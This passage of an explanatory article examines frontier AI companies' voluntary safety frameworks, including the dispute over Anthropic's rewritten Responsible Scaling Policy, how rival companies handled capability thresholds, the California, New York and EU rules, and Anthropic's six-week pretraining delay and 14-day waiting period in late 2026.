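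Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. But he still calls the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and expects it to make coordination harder among companies and with governments. He considers it important that the old escape clause let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent protections, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pass the threshold first.

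The dispute is partly about what people at Anthropic had said. Hubinger told the early critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't make their systems robust against state-backed hackers. Hubinger had also thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and after the rewrite the market's probability was near zero.

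Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, rejects the charge. In the forum debate, he replied that a completely new kind of risk policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed that only the details would change. His earlier writing had presented voluntary commitments as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. He granted that the complaints probably had some truth to them, but was surprised that so few people could say exactly who had promised them what.

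One commenter granted that Karnofsky had a point, but quoted a line from his 2024 paper about delaying AI development if the safeguards need more time. The commenter thought it would be odd if that line had an unstated exception for a company whose rivals were not delaying. Karnofsky replied by pointing to the escape clause suggested later in the paper. He is right about his own writing, but the critics have the better case about Anthropic's conduct, because the policy and some of its defenders gave readers a much firmer impression than he did, and Anthropic benefited from that impression. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

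The two sides agree more than they appear to. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Karnofsky thinks there is much less political will to slow AI than he had hoped. Hubinger now says people should put less faith in the original plan, because it depended on turning voluntary policies into regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should push much harder for strong rules.

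Better drafting would have helped with one weakness, which is that Anthropic can drop a promise and act on the new rule the same day. Its policy only requires it to publish a change by the day the change takes effect. With a notice period of, say, six months, a company could still change its mind, but it could not abandon a promise in the week it became inconvenient, and rivals, regulators and employees would have time to respond.

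### What other companies did at their thresholds

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both companies' frameworks account for less careful rivals. OpenAI's lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its measures may protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 therefore moved it closer to its rivals' position.

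In 2025, each of the three companies had a model that came near a threshold for biological weapons. All three took precautions without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, and they released the model.

| Company and date | What happened | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold | Activated ASL-3 protections at launch | None announced |
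| OpenAI, July 2025 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, without definitive evidence | Applied the safeguards for that level at launch | None announced |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction | Added precautions and tested further | None announced |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Judged Astra a Critical hacking risk | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Yes, though the July break-ins may have contributed |
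| Anthropic, November 2026 | Declared its AI research threshold met | Announced a delay to pretraining 20 days later | Yes, but with no stated link to the threshold |

In February 2025, xAI promised to finish its safety framework within three months. It missed that deadline and released Grok 4 in July, before publishing the final framework in August.

The lack of delays in 2025 has two possible explanations. The frameworks may have worked by getting companies to prepare their safeguards on time, or they may have required only what the companies would have done anyway. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations if companies published when each safeguard was ready and when the model would otherwise have launched, because the dates would show whether the model had waited for the safeguard. No company routinely publishes both dates.

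OpenAI's pause in 2026 is the best example of a framework causing a delay, because the company had promised in advance to pause at the Critical level. OpenAI also denied that it was reacting directly to the attack on Hugging Face, which supports the view that the framework caused the pause, although a company in that position would prefer to be seen following its own rules. Astra was publicly available by the autumn.

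By contrast, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and decided in August to keep a stronger model internal. Both were judgment calls, since its policy required neither. A company's leaders can evidently hold back a model without a written trigger. But they can also choose to release it, and outsiders couldn't then say that they had broken a rule.

### What the law now requires

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Apart from incident reporting, the main requirements are:

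| Rule | What it compels | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally | Where to set thresholds, which safeguards to adopt and whether ever to pause |
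| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a new state office to oversee developers | Much the same |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft | How to do so |
| The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Signatories define levels of risk in advance and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

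The two state laws require companies to have a framework, but they don't require the framework to be good. A developer in California could comply by publishing and following a framework that contains no commitment to pause. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

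California's law makes it riskier to ignore a published promise than it would be under a purely voluntary policy. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the roughly $140 million it might cost to rent chips for the smallest training run the law covers. Bad publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does. The law also gives companies a reason to write modest rules, because it punishes them for breaking their own. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

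The European code comes closest to a real if-then commitment, because its signatories promise not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. They write the test for acceptability themselves, though the European Commission can challenge it and can restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to both.

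None of these laws requires a company to stop at a stated level of capability. Amodei's November essay proposes to fill part of this gap by giving the government power to block the release, internal training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects the decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risk well. The proposal partly addresses Williams and Freund's criticism in March that Anthropic was pushing too weakly for regulation.

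### The delay of November 2026

The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The extra weeks were mainly for protecting the new model's weights and improving its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

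Three stated conditions could have caused the delay to pretraining. Amodei ruled out the first, an incident, along with any credible concern that one had occurred. The second is the AI research threshold. Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and said on November 10 that it had. But the policy's planned safeguards for this threshold don't include a delay.

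The third is Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model. Declaring the threshold met may have satisfied the condition about the model's capability. The condition about the lead seems less likely to have been met, since Amodei himself said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He did not cite the promise either.

So no published trigger caused the delay, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, though an indirect link is quite possible. Zinner notes that on November 10 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and one would expect those to include a higher standard of security and alignment. If so, the threshold worked by making managers reconsider, even though no rule required them to stop. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the standard and the date it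 was adopted. Without the standard, nobody outside the company can check in January whether Anthropic has met it or just decided to stop waiting.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Others replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause, and that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Audited figures for how Anthropic used its compute from November to January would be better evidence than either argument.

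Even a genuine delay to one training run does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that this six-week delay will postpone them by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", and he may be right about the effect on Anthropic, which could lose a good part of its lead in a close commercial race.

That makes the delay a poor example of pacing, but its main stated purpose was to make one model safer. It should be judged by whether the weights are harder to steal and the model better behaved than they would have been in November. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week pause in one stage of training, while research continued, probably doesn't meet that condition.

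The smaller announcement may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also values the practice a company would get in working under such a rule.

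The waiting period is also a better if-then commitment than most earlier ones. Its trigger is the end of a training run, which has a definite date, and its response is a fixed wait of 14 days. Its weak points are that Anthropic calls it an "experiment", and so can stop whenever it likes, and that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. An outside evaluator with access to the company's logs could confirm that the 14 days had passed and record any new model that Anthropic had exempted.
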